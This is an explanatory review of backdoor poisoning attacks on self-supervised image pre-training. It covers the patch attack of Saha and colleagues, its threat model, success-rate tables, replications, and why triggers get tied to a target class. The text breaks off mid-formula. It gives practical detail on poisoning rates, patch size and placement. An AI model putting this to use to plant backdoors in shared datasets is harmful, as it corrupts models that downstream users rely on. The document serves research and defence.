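# Backdoor poisoning of unlabelled image data for self-supervised pre-training

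## Pre-training on unlabelled images, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour of a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the data someone else uses to train the model. Most early research on these attacks used labelled data, in which each image is tagged with what it shows. Since 2021, researchers have shown that models which learn from unlabelled photographs are also vulnerable.

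Suppose an attacker pastes a small square of blurred colours on several hundred photographs of Rottweilers and puts them online. A script collects them along with many other pictures, and a developer trains a network on the whole collection without labels. Someone else then builds a classifier on top of that network, using a small set of correctly labelled, unaltered photographs. The classifier labels ordinary pictures of cats and Rottweilers correctly, but it may well label a cat as a Rottweiler if the picture has the coloured square pasted on it. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on the Rottweiler case. With the square pasted on every test image, the classifier mislabelled 25 pictures of other things as "Rottweiler" when the network had learned from clean data, and 458 when it had learned from the poisoned collection.

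The network was trained on unlabelled images, and its training data did not contain the word "Rottweiler". To understand how it could still learn to associate the square with the dog, one has to know what such a network learns from.

### From unlabelled photographs to a classifier

Self-supervised pre-training means training a model on unlabelled data with a task made from the data itself. For images, a common task is to recognise that two altered images come from the same photograph. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple form of this procedure, called SimCLR.

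The software takes a batch of images and makes two views of each. For each view, it cuts out a random part of the image, resizes it, sometimes flips it, distorts its colours and blurs it. A neural network called the encoder then turns each view into a list of numbers, its representation. In SimCLR's standard set-up, the encoder is a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and the list has 2,048 numbers. A small additional network, the projection head, condenses these to 128. A formula called the loss gives a lower value when the two views of one image are similar to each other and different from views of other images, and the software adjusts the weights of both networks to lower it. When training ends, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

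Two crops of one photograph may have hardly a pixel in common, one showing a dog's muzzle and the other its back. To give both a similar representation, an encoder has to pick up something they share, but the task leaves open what that is. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of a single photograph usually have a similar distribution of colours, and that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. They suspected that networks use this shortcut instead of learning about objects, so SimCLR also distorts the colours. Combining cropping with colour distortion made the task harder and the representations much better.

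The encoder cannot classify images by itself, so the user trains a downstream classifier on a small labelled dataset. The simplest kind keeps the encoder frozen, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation for each class, and picks the class with the highest sum. Alternatively, the user can fine-tune the encoder by continuing to adjust its weights on the labelled images. Few labels are needed. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labels of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, SimCLR had the right class among its top five guesses 85.8% of the time. Saha and colleagues mostly used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 of those classes with some 1,300 training images each, so 1% of the labels is about 13 per class.

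This split between encoder and classifier matters for the attack because a classifier trained on 13 clean images of Rottweilers learns which region of the encoder's output belongs to Rottweilers, and it gives the same label to anything else the encoder places there. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes pre-training followed by fine-tuning or a light prediction head as a standard pipeline.

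### The loss

SimCLR and several related methods use a loss named InfoNCE, which Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, use it in a form that amounts to

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

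Let $q$ be the network's vector for one view of an image. Then $s_0$ is the similarity of $q$ to its partner, the vector for the other view of the same image, and $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the similarities of $q$ to $K$ negatives, which are vectors for views of other images. All vectors have length one, and the similarity of two vectors is their dot product. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The developer chooses the temperature $\tau$, a positive constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The exponential function raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the given power, which makes every term positive, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

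The fraction is the probability that a classifier would pick the right partner for $q$ out of $K+1$ candidates. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1.

In an example with two negatives and a temperature of 0.2, $q$ has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and similarities of 0.2 and 0 to the negatives. Dividing by 0.2 gives 4, 1 and 0, and the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. The fraction is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94, and the loss is 0.07. If the two views had a similarity of only 0.2, the fraction would be 2.7 / 6.4, or 0.42, and the loss would be 0.86. Training would then change the weights to turn $q$ towards its partner and away from the negatives. Raising the temperature to $\tau = 1$ would reduce the first fraction from 0.94 to 0.50.

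Real training uses many more negatives. Saha and colleagues kept 65,536 for one of their methods. If the encoder could not tell any of the candidates apart, the fraction would be 1/65,537 and the loss about 11.1. The formula does not refer to classes. It treats only two views of the same picture as belonging together, so another photograph of a Rottweiler counts as a negative just as a photograph of a teapot does.

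### Methods that match views, and methods that do not

Methods that make the representations of two views of one image similar, called view-matching methods from here on, share a difficulty. An encoder that returned the same list of numbers for every picture would match all views perfectly and be useless. Negatives rule this out, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains, because they push the representations of unrelated images apart. Some methods do without negatives and avoid the collapse by other means. Five view-matching methods recur in the literature on backdoors:

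- SimCLR takes its negatives from the same batch. It needs large batches for this reason; a batch of 8,192 images gives each pair of views 16,382 negatives.
- MoCo v2, which Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, also minimises InfoNCE, but it takes the negatives from a queue of vectors computed in earlier batches, so that ordinary batches of 256 images are enough. A second encoder, a slowly moving average of the first, computes the vectors in the queue.
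- BYOL, from Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, has no negatives. One network sees the first view and learns to predict what a second network, again a slow average of the first, outputs for the other view.
- SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, drops the slow average as well. One encoder processes both views, a small predictor tries to turn one output into the other, and the update treats that other output as a constant. Without this last device, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance.
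- MSF, from Abbasi Koohpayegani, Tejankar and Pirsiavash (2021), in *Mean Shift for Self-Supervised Learning*, pulls a view towards the other view and also towards that view's nearest neighbours among recently seen images. With a single neighbour it is identical to BYOL.

Unlike the other methods, MSF therefore brings together different photographs as well as views of the same photograph, which may matter for poisoning.

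Other kinds of pre-training do not compare views. Jigsaw cuts an image into tiles, shuffles them and trains the network to predict their order. RotNet rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of an image (75% in the experiments of Saha and colleagues) and learns to fill in the rest. Jigsaw and RotNet are older and much weaker. With clean pre-training and 1% of the labels of ImageNet-100, both reached an accuracy of about 20%, against 50% for MoCo v2 and 60% for BYOL. Jigsaw and RotNet are still useful for comparison, because they show what happens to the trigger when training does not pull two views together.

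### Backdoors in labelled data

The idea of a backdoor comes from supervised learning, or training with labels. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a particular sticker on it. They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network and receives a backdoored one that performs well on all the customer's tests. Even after they retrained the sign network for another task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

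The same effect is within reach of an attacker who only supplies data. In the basic version, the attacker takes images of various things, pastes the trigger on them and gives them all the label of the target class, the class to which triggered images should later go. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, state the resulting training objective, which for $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned images comes to

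$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(h(z_j), t)$$

The first term is the usual training objective, in which the classifier $h$ should assign each clean image $x_i$ its label $y_i$, and $\ell$ measures the error. In the second term, $h$ should assign each poisoned image $z_j$ to the target class $t$. Each term is an average over its images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Someone who only contributes data cannot choose $\lambda$, but can influence the balance through the number of poisoned images.

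False labels are easy to spot, since anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" will see that something is wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this by adding the trigger only to images that really belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes an early example. Clean-label training links the trigger to the target class less strongly, because the network can classify a Rottweiler carrying the trigger by recognising the dog. If a stop sign carrying the trigger is labelled "speed limit", the network has to use the trigger to match the label. Saha and colleagues mention later attackers who altered the images using adversarial perturbations (small, calculated changes to the pixels) or generative models, and others who hid the trigger completely in the poisoned images.

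An attack on unlabelled data resembles a clean-label attack. The attacker has no label to falsify, so the only way to tie the trigger to Rottweilers is to put it on pictures of Rottweilers. But here even the correct label is absent. Without $y_i$ and $t$, neither term of the formula above can be computed, and the attacker can affect the later classifier only through the representations. The downstream user's clean labelled photographs supply the name of the target class afterwards. In Saha and colleagues' tests, these photographs never included any of the poisoned images.

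### What the attacker can do

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In Saha and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can publish images and hope that a collection script picks up some of them. The attacker does not control the training and does not need to know the network's architecture, the optimiser or the training settings. Li and colleagues' attacker does not know the encoder, the classifier or whether the user will fine-tune the whole model, but does have a small set of target-class images to work on. *DEFUSE* (2026) keeps this definition of data poisoning and assumes the attacker knows only that the victim uses self-supervised training. The attacker also wants the finished classifier to do well on ordinary images, because a visible loss of accuracy could lead someone to investigate.

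These powers are modest, and realistic for models built on web images. In 2019, He and colleagues pre-trained on 940 million public Instagram pictures. But the threat model favours the attacker by assuming that the downstream classifier has a class for the attacker's target, such as Rottweilers. It always did in Saha and colleagues' main experiments, because they took the pre-training and labelled images from the same 100 classes. A real attacker would have to guess what someone will later want to classify.

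Much of the literature on "backdoors in self-supervised learning" assumes an attacker who can do far more than poison data. The attacker runs the pre-training, or alters a finished encoder, and then releases the result for others to download. *DEFUSE* calls this training manipulation. BadEncoder, from 2021, is the founding example. According to *FIDA* (2026), it makes an encoder give triggered images the representation the attacker wants, while clean images are represented as before. Saha and colleagues note that this requires a clean encoder, a set of training images, and reference examples from the downstream task. In *DSBA* (2026), the attacker is the model's provider, who fully controls the architecture and the training pipeline but does not know the downstream task.

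An attacker who controls training can add a term for the backdoor to the loss, which is impossible for one who only contributes photographs. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks with control over training as powerful and existing data-poisoning attacks as limited in effect. High success rates for a manipulated encoder are therefore no evidence of what poisoned photographs can do. A developer who trains an encoder on web images needs to worry only about the photographs, but one who downloads an encoder has to consider both that the provider may be dishonest and that an honest provider may have trained on poisoned data.

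Models such as CLIP are a separate case because they learn by matching images with their captions. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) describes how malicious image-caption pairs can plant a backdoor in these models. A caption that names the target class can serve much the same purpose as a false label, and the stamped picture need not show that class. Kuniyilh and Machacy report that Carlini and Terzis succeeded by poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data, but that study used CLIP, so the figure does not apply to photographs without captions.

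### How to count successes

Three measurements recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the classifier labels correctly. False positives are images of other classes that it assigns to the target class. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that are false positives.

Saha and colleagues report raw counts of false positives, which are hard to interpret without the maximum possible count. That maximum is 4,950, because ImageNet-100 has 5,000 validation images, 50 for each of its 100 classes, and the 50 in the target class cannot be false positives. MoCo v2 averaged 461 false positives over ten combinations of target class and trigger, an attack success rate of 9.3%. Clean encoders averaged 23, or 0.5%.

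The number of classes also affects the success rate. Random guessing would send 1% of the images to the target class if there were 100 classes, but 10% with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 10.5% on CIFAR-10 for one variant of an earlier attack and rightly treat it as a failure. They also seem to have left the target class's own images in the count. The classifier was right on 80% of clean images, so if its errors were spread evenly, only about 2% of the images from other classes would land in any particular wrong class. Low success rates on CIFAR-10 may therefore include several percentage points that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

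A fall in accuracy on triggered images is weaker evidence of a backdoor than a rise in false positives, because the pasted square also covers part of the picture. The square lowered the accuracy of clean MoCo v2 encoders from 49.9% to 47.0%. Poisoned encoders scored 42.5% with the square, so only the 4.5 points between them and the clean encoders' 47.0% can count as an effect of the poisoning. Li and colleagues still rely on the drop in accuracy when the downstream classes differ from the pre-training classes, because there may then be no target class in which to count false positives.

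## The first attack, which stamps one class with a patch

The Rottweiler experiment comes from the first study of backdoors in encoders that learn from unlabelled images alone. Saha and colleagues released it in 2021 and published it in 2022 at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Later researchers call the attack SSL-Backdoor or SSLBKD and compare their own attacks with it. The attacker pastes a patch of 50 × 50 pixels on half of the target class's training images, at a random place in each. In ImageNet-100, this poisons about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training set. After pre-training, Saha and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, using clean labelled images amounting to 1% of the training set. They tested it on all 5,000 validation images, with the patch pasted at a random place in each.

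The patch covers about 5% of the usual 224 × 224 pixel image. Poisoned pictures make up 0.5% of the collection, but they are all of Rottweilers, the target class, and half of the Rottweiler pictures carry the patch.

Saha and colleagues ran the experiment with ten randomly chosen target classes, each paired with its own patch. The patches came from earlier work on backdoors in labelled data and are random images of 4 × 4 pixels, enlarged until the colours blend. They used a ResNet-18 encoder, which is smaller than the ResNet-50, because pre-training takes a lot of compute. Pre-training one ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 took about 12 hours on two graphics cards.

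The following table gives averages over the ten pairs. Both false-positive counts are for patched validation images, and the success rate is the poisoned encoder's count divided by 4,950, the maximum possible.

| Method | Share of labels | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
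| MoCo v2 | 1% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 1% | 60.0% | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 1% | 59.0% | 60.1% | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| MoCo v2 | 10% | 62.2% | 61.6% | 19 | 606 | 12.2% |
| BYOL | 10% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 17 | 1,872 | 37.8% |
| MSF | 10% | 67.5% | 68.4% | 14 | 1,491 | 30.1% |

Poisoning hardly changes accuracy on clean images, so a user who tests the classifier on them would notice nothing. With 1% of the labels, clean accuracy rises by more than a point for BYOL and MSF, but this is probably chance, because Saha and colleagues compared ten poisoned encoders per method with a single clean one. The poison barely affected Jigsaw and RotNet, which do not match views.

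The attack gets stronger when the user has more labelled images. These images are all clean, but they don't dilute the backdoor because they don't change the frozen encoder. Li and colleagues saw the same with CTRL, their own attack, which adds a faint repeating pattern to the whole image instead of a patch. Their explanation is that the encoder has already mixed triggered images with images of the target class, and more labelled examples make the classifier more likely to assign the whole mixture to that class.

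Even in the best case in the table, more than six in ten triggered images are not classified as the target class. Later papers offer two reasons. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) argues that the attack only weakly links the patch to the class as a whole, because both views of a poisoned image come from the same picture of the target class. Chen and colleagues note that a picture of a panda with a patch on it still shows a panda. Nothing in the attack teaches the encoder to ignore the animal, so the panda's features may outweigh the patch.

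### Differences between targets, and a repetition

Results varied widely around these averages. With MoCo v2 and 1% of the labels, the patch made the classifier label 1,480 images "tabby cat" (29.9%) but only 96 "pickup truck" (1.9%). With BYOL, the counts ranged from 289 for "vacuum cleaner" (5.8%) to 3,682 for "gas mask" (74.4%). Each class had only one patch and one training run per method, so it is impossible to tell whether the class, the patch or chance caused the differences.

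In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack with the same ten pairs to test a defence called PatchSearch. Two of them, Tejankar and Pirsiavash, had worked on the original study, and the team reused its code to pre-train the MoCo v2 and BYOL encoders, so this was not an independent check. They also attacked a ViT-B encoder pre-trained with MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a grid of small squares.

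The next table shows false positives on patched images for each target class, with 0.5% of the training set poisoned and 1% of the labels used.

| Target class | MoCo v2, Saha and colleagues | MoCo v2, Tejankar and colleagues | BYOL, Saha and colleagues | BYOL, Tejankar and colleagues | MSF, Saha and colleagues | MoCo-v3, Tejankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 458 | 1,094 | 966 | 1,927 | 14 | 1,412 |
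| Tabby cat | 1,480 | 1,902 | 1,869 | 2,338 | 35 | 2,355 |
| Ambulance | 103 | 103 | 916 | 896 | 2,520 | 749 |
| Pickup truck | 96 | 115 | 378 | 1,431 | 334 | 805 |
| Laptop | 525 | 466 | 1,823 | 356 | 1,321 | 2,172 |
| Goose | 352 | 194 | 2,635 | 3,391 | 607 | 1,693 |
| Pirate ship | 466 | 573 | 1,045 | 2,439 | 1,435 | 916 |
| Gas mask | 235 | 561 | 3,682 | 2,722 | 1,309 | 2,558 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 243 | 424 | 289 | 3,210 | 624 | 1,847 |
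| American lobster | 653 | 1,599 | 820 | 2,087 | 103 | 2,582 |
| Average | 461 | 703 | 1,442 | 2,080 | 830 | 1,709 |

In the repetition, the average success rates were 14.2% for MoCo v2, 42.0% for BYOL and 34.5% for MoCo-v3, compared with 0.5% to 0.7% for clean encoders. Evidently, using a newer and more accurate encoder does not by itself protect against the attack. Poisoning again did not visibly reduce clean accuracy, which was 70.6% for the poisoned MoCo-v3 encoders and 70.5% for the clean one.

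With MoCo v2, the two easiest targets (tabby cat and lobster) and the two hardest (ambulance and pickup truck) are the same in both studies, so the class or its patch must matter. With BYOL, chance also seems to play a large part, since the count for the vacuum cleaner went from 289 to 3,210 even though the patch and poisoning rate were the same. The classifiers may explain some of this change, because even the clean BYOL encoder scored higher in the repetition (65.7% against 60.0%).

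Tejankar and colleagues also tested BYOL encoders during pre-training. An encoder poisoned with Rottweilers produced 73 false positives after 20 of the 200 passes through the data, when it was still poor at recognising anything. After 60 passes it produced 3,145. The count then fell to 1,787 after 80 passes, rose to 2,690 after 100, and was 1,927 at the end. The attack thus grows stronger as the encoder learns, but later on the result depends a good deal on when training stops. A count for one class is a rough measurement, so the averages over ten classes are more reliable.

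A low count also does not always mean that the patch had no effect. With MSF and the Rottweiler, 14 patched images were classified as the target, against 15 with the clean encoder. Yet accuracy on the patched images was 38.8%, compared with 53.9% for the clean encoder, a difference of about 750 errors. The tabby cat shows the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that the poisoned encoder gathered the patched images in one region, and the classifier, trained on about 13 labelled Rottweilers, assigned that region to another class. With ten times as many labels, Saha and colleagues counted 382 false positives for the Rottweiler instead of 14. The low count for BYOL and the laptop in the repetition may be wrong, or it may be a similar case, because accuracy on those images fell to 16.1%, the lowest of all ten targets.

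Making the patch bigger did not consistently strengthen the attack. With BYOL and the Rottweiler, patches of 50, 75 and 100 pixels produced 1,927, 1,588 and 2,482 false positives. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Tejankar and colleagues let the two larger patches lie anywhere but kept the smallest away from the edges. Pasting five patches on each poisoned image, covering about a quarter of it, raised the average for MoCo-v3 from 1,709 to 1,997 false positives.

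### A thousand classes

A single class makes up only 0.1% of the full ImageNet, so Saha and colleagues stamped every training image of a Rottweiler, about 1,300 in all, and pre-trained an encoder with MoCo v2. They tested it with the patch on the 50,000 validation images, 49,950 of which show something other than a Rottweiler. Of those 49,950, 1,013 were misclassified as Rottweilers, a success rate of 2.0%, compared with 52, or 0.1%, for the clean encoder. Accuracy on unpatched images was 29.7% with the poisoned encoder and 30.0% with the clean one.

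The 2% rate is low, but it is about twenty times the clean encoder's rate, much the same increase as for MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100. ImageNet-1k also has far more classes in which a triggered image can end up, and many of them resemble the target. The five classes that received the most false positives were all dog breeds (Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler). The patch seems to have moved images towards dogs in general, but not always to the target breed.

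The accuracy figures support this. On patched images, the poisoned encoder scored 19.5% and the clean one 25.1%, a difference of 2,800 images. Only 961 more images than before went to "Rottweiler", so other wrong answers increased by more than 1,800. Saha and colleagues name the breeds but don't give their counts, so it is unclear how many of these answers were dogs. Answers naming another breed are failures for an attacker who wants exactly "Rottweiler", but the 2.0% understates the danger if the attacker would accept any dog.

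They then tried to exploit the spill by targeting a group of related classes. Using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, they picked ten kinds of cat, from Persian and Siamese cats to tigers, lynxes and jaguars, and stamped one tenth of the images in each class. The poisoning rate stayed at 0.1%. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats. The Egyptian cat received 1,538, the tabby cat 608 and the tiger cat 561. The Egyptian cat received more false positives than the Rottweiler had, although only about 130 of its own training images carried the patch. An attacker who cannot foresee which classes a later user will choose might find this version more useful, though it gives little control over which cat the classifier predicts.

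### Stamping images at random

Saha and colleagues also tested an untargeted attack, which aims only to make the classifier worse when the trigger is present. They stamped a random 5% of ImageNet-100, about 6,500 images from all classes, and repeated this with five of the patches. MoCo v2 encoders averaged 41.7% on patched images across the five patches, compared with 46.6% for the clean encoder.

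Saha and colleagues describe this loss as much smaller than in the targeted attack. That is true when it is compared with the losses for BYOL and MSF, which were about 15 points in the targeted attack, but not for MoCo v2, the method they used here. MoCo v2 lost 4.5 points in the targeted attack at a rate of 0.5%, and 4.9 points in the untargeted one. Random stamping took ten times as many images to do roughly the same harm. Their explanation is that a patch that appears on everything does not become associated with anything in particular.

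The patch earlier paired with the Rottweiler caused most of the loss, bringing accuracy down to 30.6%. The ambulance's patch did no harm, with accuracy at 46.5% for the poisoned encoder and 46.4% for the clean one. In the targeted experiments with MoCo v2, too, the Rottweiler's patch caused a large drop in accuracy and the ambulance's hardly any. This suggests that some of the variation between targets is due to the patches, regardless of the class they are on.

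### Why other groups report lower figures

Li and colleagues ran the patch attack as a baseline for CTRL, and it succeeded much less often than in the original study by Saha and colleagues. With 1% of the ImageNet-100 training set poisoned, twice the usual rate, its success rate was 10.2% for SimCLR, 7.6% for BYOL and 5.5% for SimSiam. Saha and colleagues reached about 34% at that rate with MoCo v2, a close relative of SimCLR. In their introduction, Li and colleagues cite the original study for a success rate of 2% or less on ImageNet-100, but the averages it reports for view-matching methods on that dataset range from 9% to 38% at the usual poisoning rate. The 2% figure matches the study's result for the full ImageNet.

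Their own measurements call for a different explanation. Several things in the set-up differ from the original, and most of them would weaken the attack:

- Li and colleagues shrank the ImageNet-100 images to 64 × 64 pixels, and they give 5 × 5 pixels as an example of the patch size. If they used that size here, the patch covered 0.6% of the image, about an eighth of its share in the original.
- The original code keeps the patch away from the edges of the image by a quarter of its width or height. Li and colleagues mention only a random position. A patch near the edge is more likely to fall outside a random crop. When they fixed it in the lower right corner, success dropped to the level of chance on every dataset.
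- Their encoders were weaker. The poisoned BYOL encoder had a clean accuracy of 43.3%, against 61.6% in the original.
- They trained the classifier on 50 images per class from the test set. ImageNet-100 has only 50 test images per class, so if they followed this rule there, the classifier had already seen every test image without the patch, together with its correct label.

No experiment separates these causes. Some evidence for the first comes from CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 × 32 pixels. Li and colleagues report 46.2% on this dataset for the patch attack with BYOL. Tejankar and colleagues used a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, which covers 6% of the image, and got 61.9% at half the poisoning rate. They seem to have divided by all 10,000 test images, and counting only the 9,000 outside the target class gives 68.7%. However, this result is for a single target class, and results for two classes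 can easily differ by that much.

Patch size does not fully explain the differences in success rate either. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into ten times as many classes, and in Li and colleagues' tests the success rate on CIFAR-100 was only 4% to 6%. The difference in the rates expected by chance accounts for about nine points of the gap between the two datasets, leaving 20 points or more unexplained.

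The most recent comparison is also unfavourable to the attack. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on six poisoning attacks. They report noticeably reduced success rates for the patch attack and conclude that it is highly sensitive to dataset resolution.

The strong results on ImageNet-100 come from two studies that share authors and code. Li and colleagues got weak results, but they changed the set-up in ways that make their test a poor guide to full-size images, so their figures do not refute the original. Still, an attacker on the open web does not control the size of the victim's images, how the software crops them or when training ends, so an attack that depends on these details is less dangerous in practice than its best results suggest.

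### When the downstream task is a different one

In all the experiments so far, the downstream classifier sorted images into the same classes as the pre-training data. Encoders are useful because people can apply them to other tasks, and Tejankar and colleagues tested one such task with Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. They stamped the patch on 700 pictures of one dish and added these pictures to ImageNet-100, where the pictures made up about 0.5% of the enlarged set. They then pre-trained an encoder on this set with BYOL and trained a classifier for the 101 dishes on it.

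The attack worked better on dishes than on ImageNet-100's own classes. Averaged over four target dishes, 3,127 of 5,000 patched pictures of other dishes were classified as the target, a success rate of 62.5%. The count ranged from 2,158 for panna cotta to 4,317 for devilled eggs. With a clean encoder, the average was 28 pictures, or 0.6%. Clean accuracy was 47.9% with poison and 47.6% without.

Two features of the set-up probably helped the attack. All the added pictures of the dish carried the patch, whereas half of the Rottweiler pictures in the standard attack were clean. The classifier also learned from 700 labelled pictures per dish instead of about 13 per class, and more labels had already made the attack stronger in Saha and colleagues' tests. The 62.5% is therefore not directly comparable with the 42.0% for BYOL on ImageNet-100.

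The experiment shows that the victim's original collection need not contain the target class, such as devilled eggs, because the attacker can add images of it along with the patch. But the attacker still has to guess that someone will later build a classifier that includes that class.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when that guess is wrong, but they used CTRL, so the results may not carry over to patches. In one test, they poisoned an encoder during pre-training on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, then trained a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The classifier was right on 55.7% of clean images and 20.5% of triggered ones. Some of this drop may come from the pattern itself, which they apply by default at twice the strength used in training.

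When the target class during pre-training was "truck" and the downstream task had no such class, the classifier tended to label triggered images "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". A similar drift occurred among ImageNet's dog breeds. The encoder has tied the trigger to a region of its output, and the classifier gives that region the best-fitting label it has. An attacker who guesses the wrong class may still cause errors, and can roughly predict which ones.

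## Why pre-training ties the trigger to the class

For the attack to work, the encoder has to detect the trigger and give triggered images much the same representation as images of the target class. It is not obvious why pre-training should produce this link, because a loss such as InfoNCE treats two photographs of Rottweilers as unrelated images, and the encoder never receives class labels.

Saha and colleagues suggest that the link between trigger and class forms because the patch is easy to detect and appears on one class only. Li and colleagues, who developed CTRL, derive the link from the formula for the similarity of two views. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CorruptEncoder, attributes it to pairs of crops in which one shows the trigger and the other shows the object. The three accounts overlap but differ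 on which pairs of views matter, and some experiments provide evidence on this point.

### An easy pattern that appears on one class

Two crops of a photograph can show very different parts of a dog, but a pasted patch looks nearly the same in both. Saha and colleagues hypothesise that the encoder can therefore match the crops easily by learning to detect the patch. Because only photographs of Rottweilers carry the patch, the encoder would also learn it as part of a Rottweiler's usual context. Later, a photograph of a cat with the patch would get a high score for "Rottweiler" because of the patch.

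By a rough calculation, an encoder that can only detect the patch could lower its loss on a poisoned view from 11.1 to 5.8 at best. MoCo v2 compares each view with 65,536 negatives, and at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 330 of these come from images with the patch. If every crop of a poisoned image contains the patch, detecting it narrows the candidates for a poisoned view from 65,537 to about 330.

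This explains the detector but not its link with the class. The loss would fall just as far if the encoder put all patched images in a separate region, well away from clean Rottweilers. To see where patched images end up, Saha and colleagues used t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, keeping neighbours together where possible. Each map shows 500 clean validation images from ten classes and 50 patched ones. The patched images lie close to the target class with a poisoned encoder but are scattered over the whole map with a clean one. The maps cover only a few targets, and the one for BYOL shows the gas mask, which had more false positives than any other target.

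Dai and colleagues found that triggered images cluster tightly whatever they originally showed, even in attacks with low success rates. Encoders therefore seem to learn the trigger more reliably than its link with the target class. That would fit the result for the MSF encoder poisoned with Rottweilers, where the patch caused hundreds of errors but no extra false positives.

### Showing the trigger in only one view

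Random cropping cuts the patch out of some views, so some training pairs have the patch in only one view. These pairs may seem to create the backdoor, since matching a patched view of a Rottweiler with an unpatched one could teach the encoder to associate the patch with the dog.

Saha and colleagues tested this idea with MoCo v2. They changed the training code so that, for each poisoned image, one randomly chosen branch received the patched version and the other received the clean original, so no pair could have the patch in both views. An attacker could not make this change, since it requires control of the training, but it isolates the effect of having the patch in both views.

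| Training data for MoCo v2 | Accuracy on patched images | False positives on patched images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 47.0% | 23 | 0.5% |
| Standard attack | 42.5% | 461 | 9.3% |
| Patch in one view only | 47.2% | 52 | 1.1% |
| Patch in one view only, plus random patched images | 47.5% | 47 | 0.9% |

Restricting the patch to one view removed more than 90% of the extra false positives and returned accuracy on patched images to the clean encoder's level. This makes sense if the encoder treats the patch as one more distortion, like a change of colour. Both views still show the dog, so the easiest way to match them is to use the dog and ignore the patch.

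The last row of the table addresses the possibility that the encoder never learned to detect the patch because training did not reward it for doing so. Saha and colleagues added the patch to a further 0.5% of the training set, chosen at random from all classes, and let it appear in both views of those images. Training then rewarded detecting the patch, but false positives stayed low. The test is not quite conclusive, because the extra images also stopped the patch from occurring only with the target class.

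How many patched pairs the control removes depends on the chance $c$ that a crop contains the patch. If the two crops are independent, both views show the patch with probability $c^2$ in the standard attack, and exactly one view shows it with probability $2c(1-c)$. When $c$ is one half, a quarter of the pairs show the patch twice, half show it once and a quarter do not show it. In the control, only one branch can show the patch, so half of the pairs still show it in exactly one view. The control removes only the pairs with the patch in both views, and without them the backdoor almost disappears.

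The patch attack also failed when Li and colleagues always put the patch in the lower right corner, where crops often miss it. If $c$ fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the share of pairs with the patch in only one view would fall from 50% to 18%, while the share with the patch in both views would fall from 25% to 1%. The attack's complete failure fits the much steeper fall in pairs with the patch in both views. However, these values of $c$ are only illustrative, and the attack might have failed simply because too few crops contained the patch.

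### The cross term in the similarity of two views

Li and colleagues offer a reason why showing the trigger in both views would link it to the class. Let $x$ be a clean image of the target class, $r$ the trigger by itself, and $z$ the image with the trigger added. The function $f$ stands for the encoder. Li and colleagues assume that the representation of the triggered image is a mixture of the other two:

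$$f(z) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

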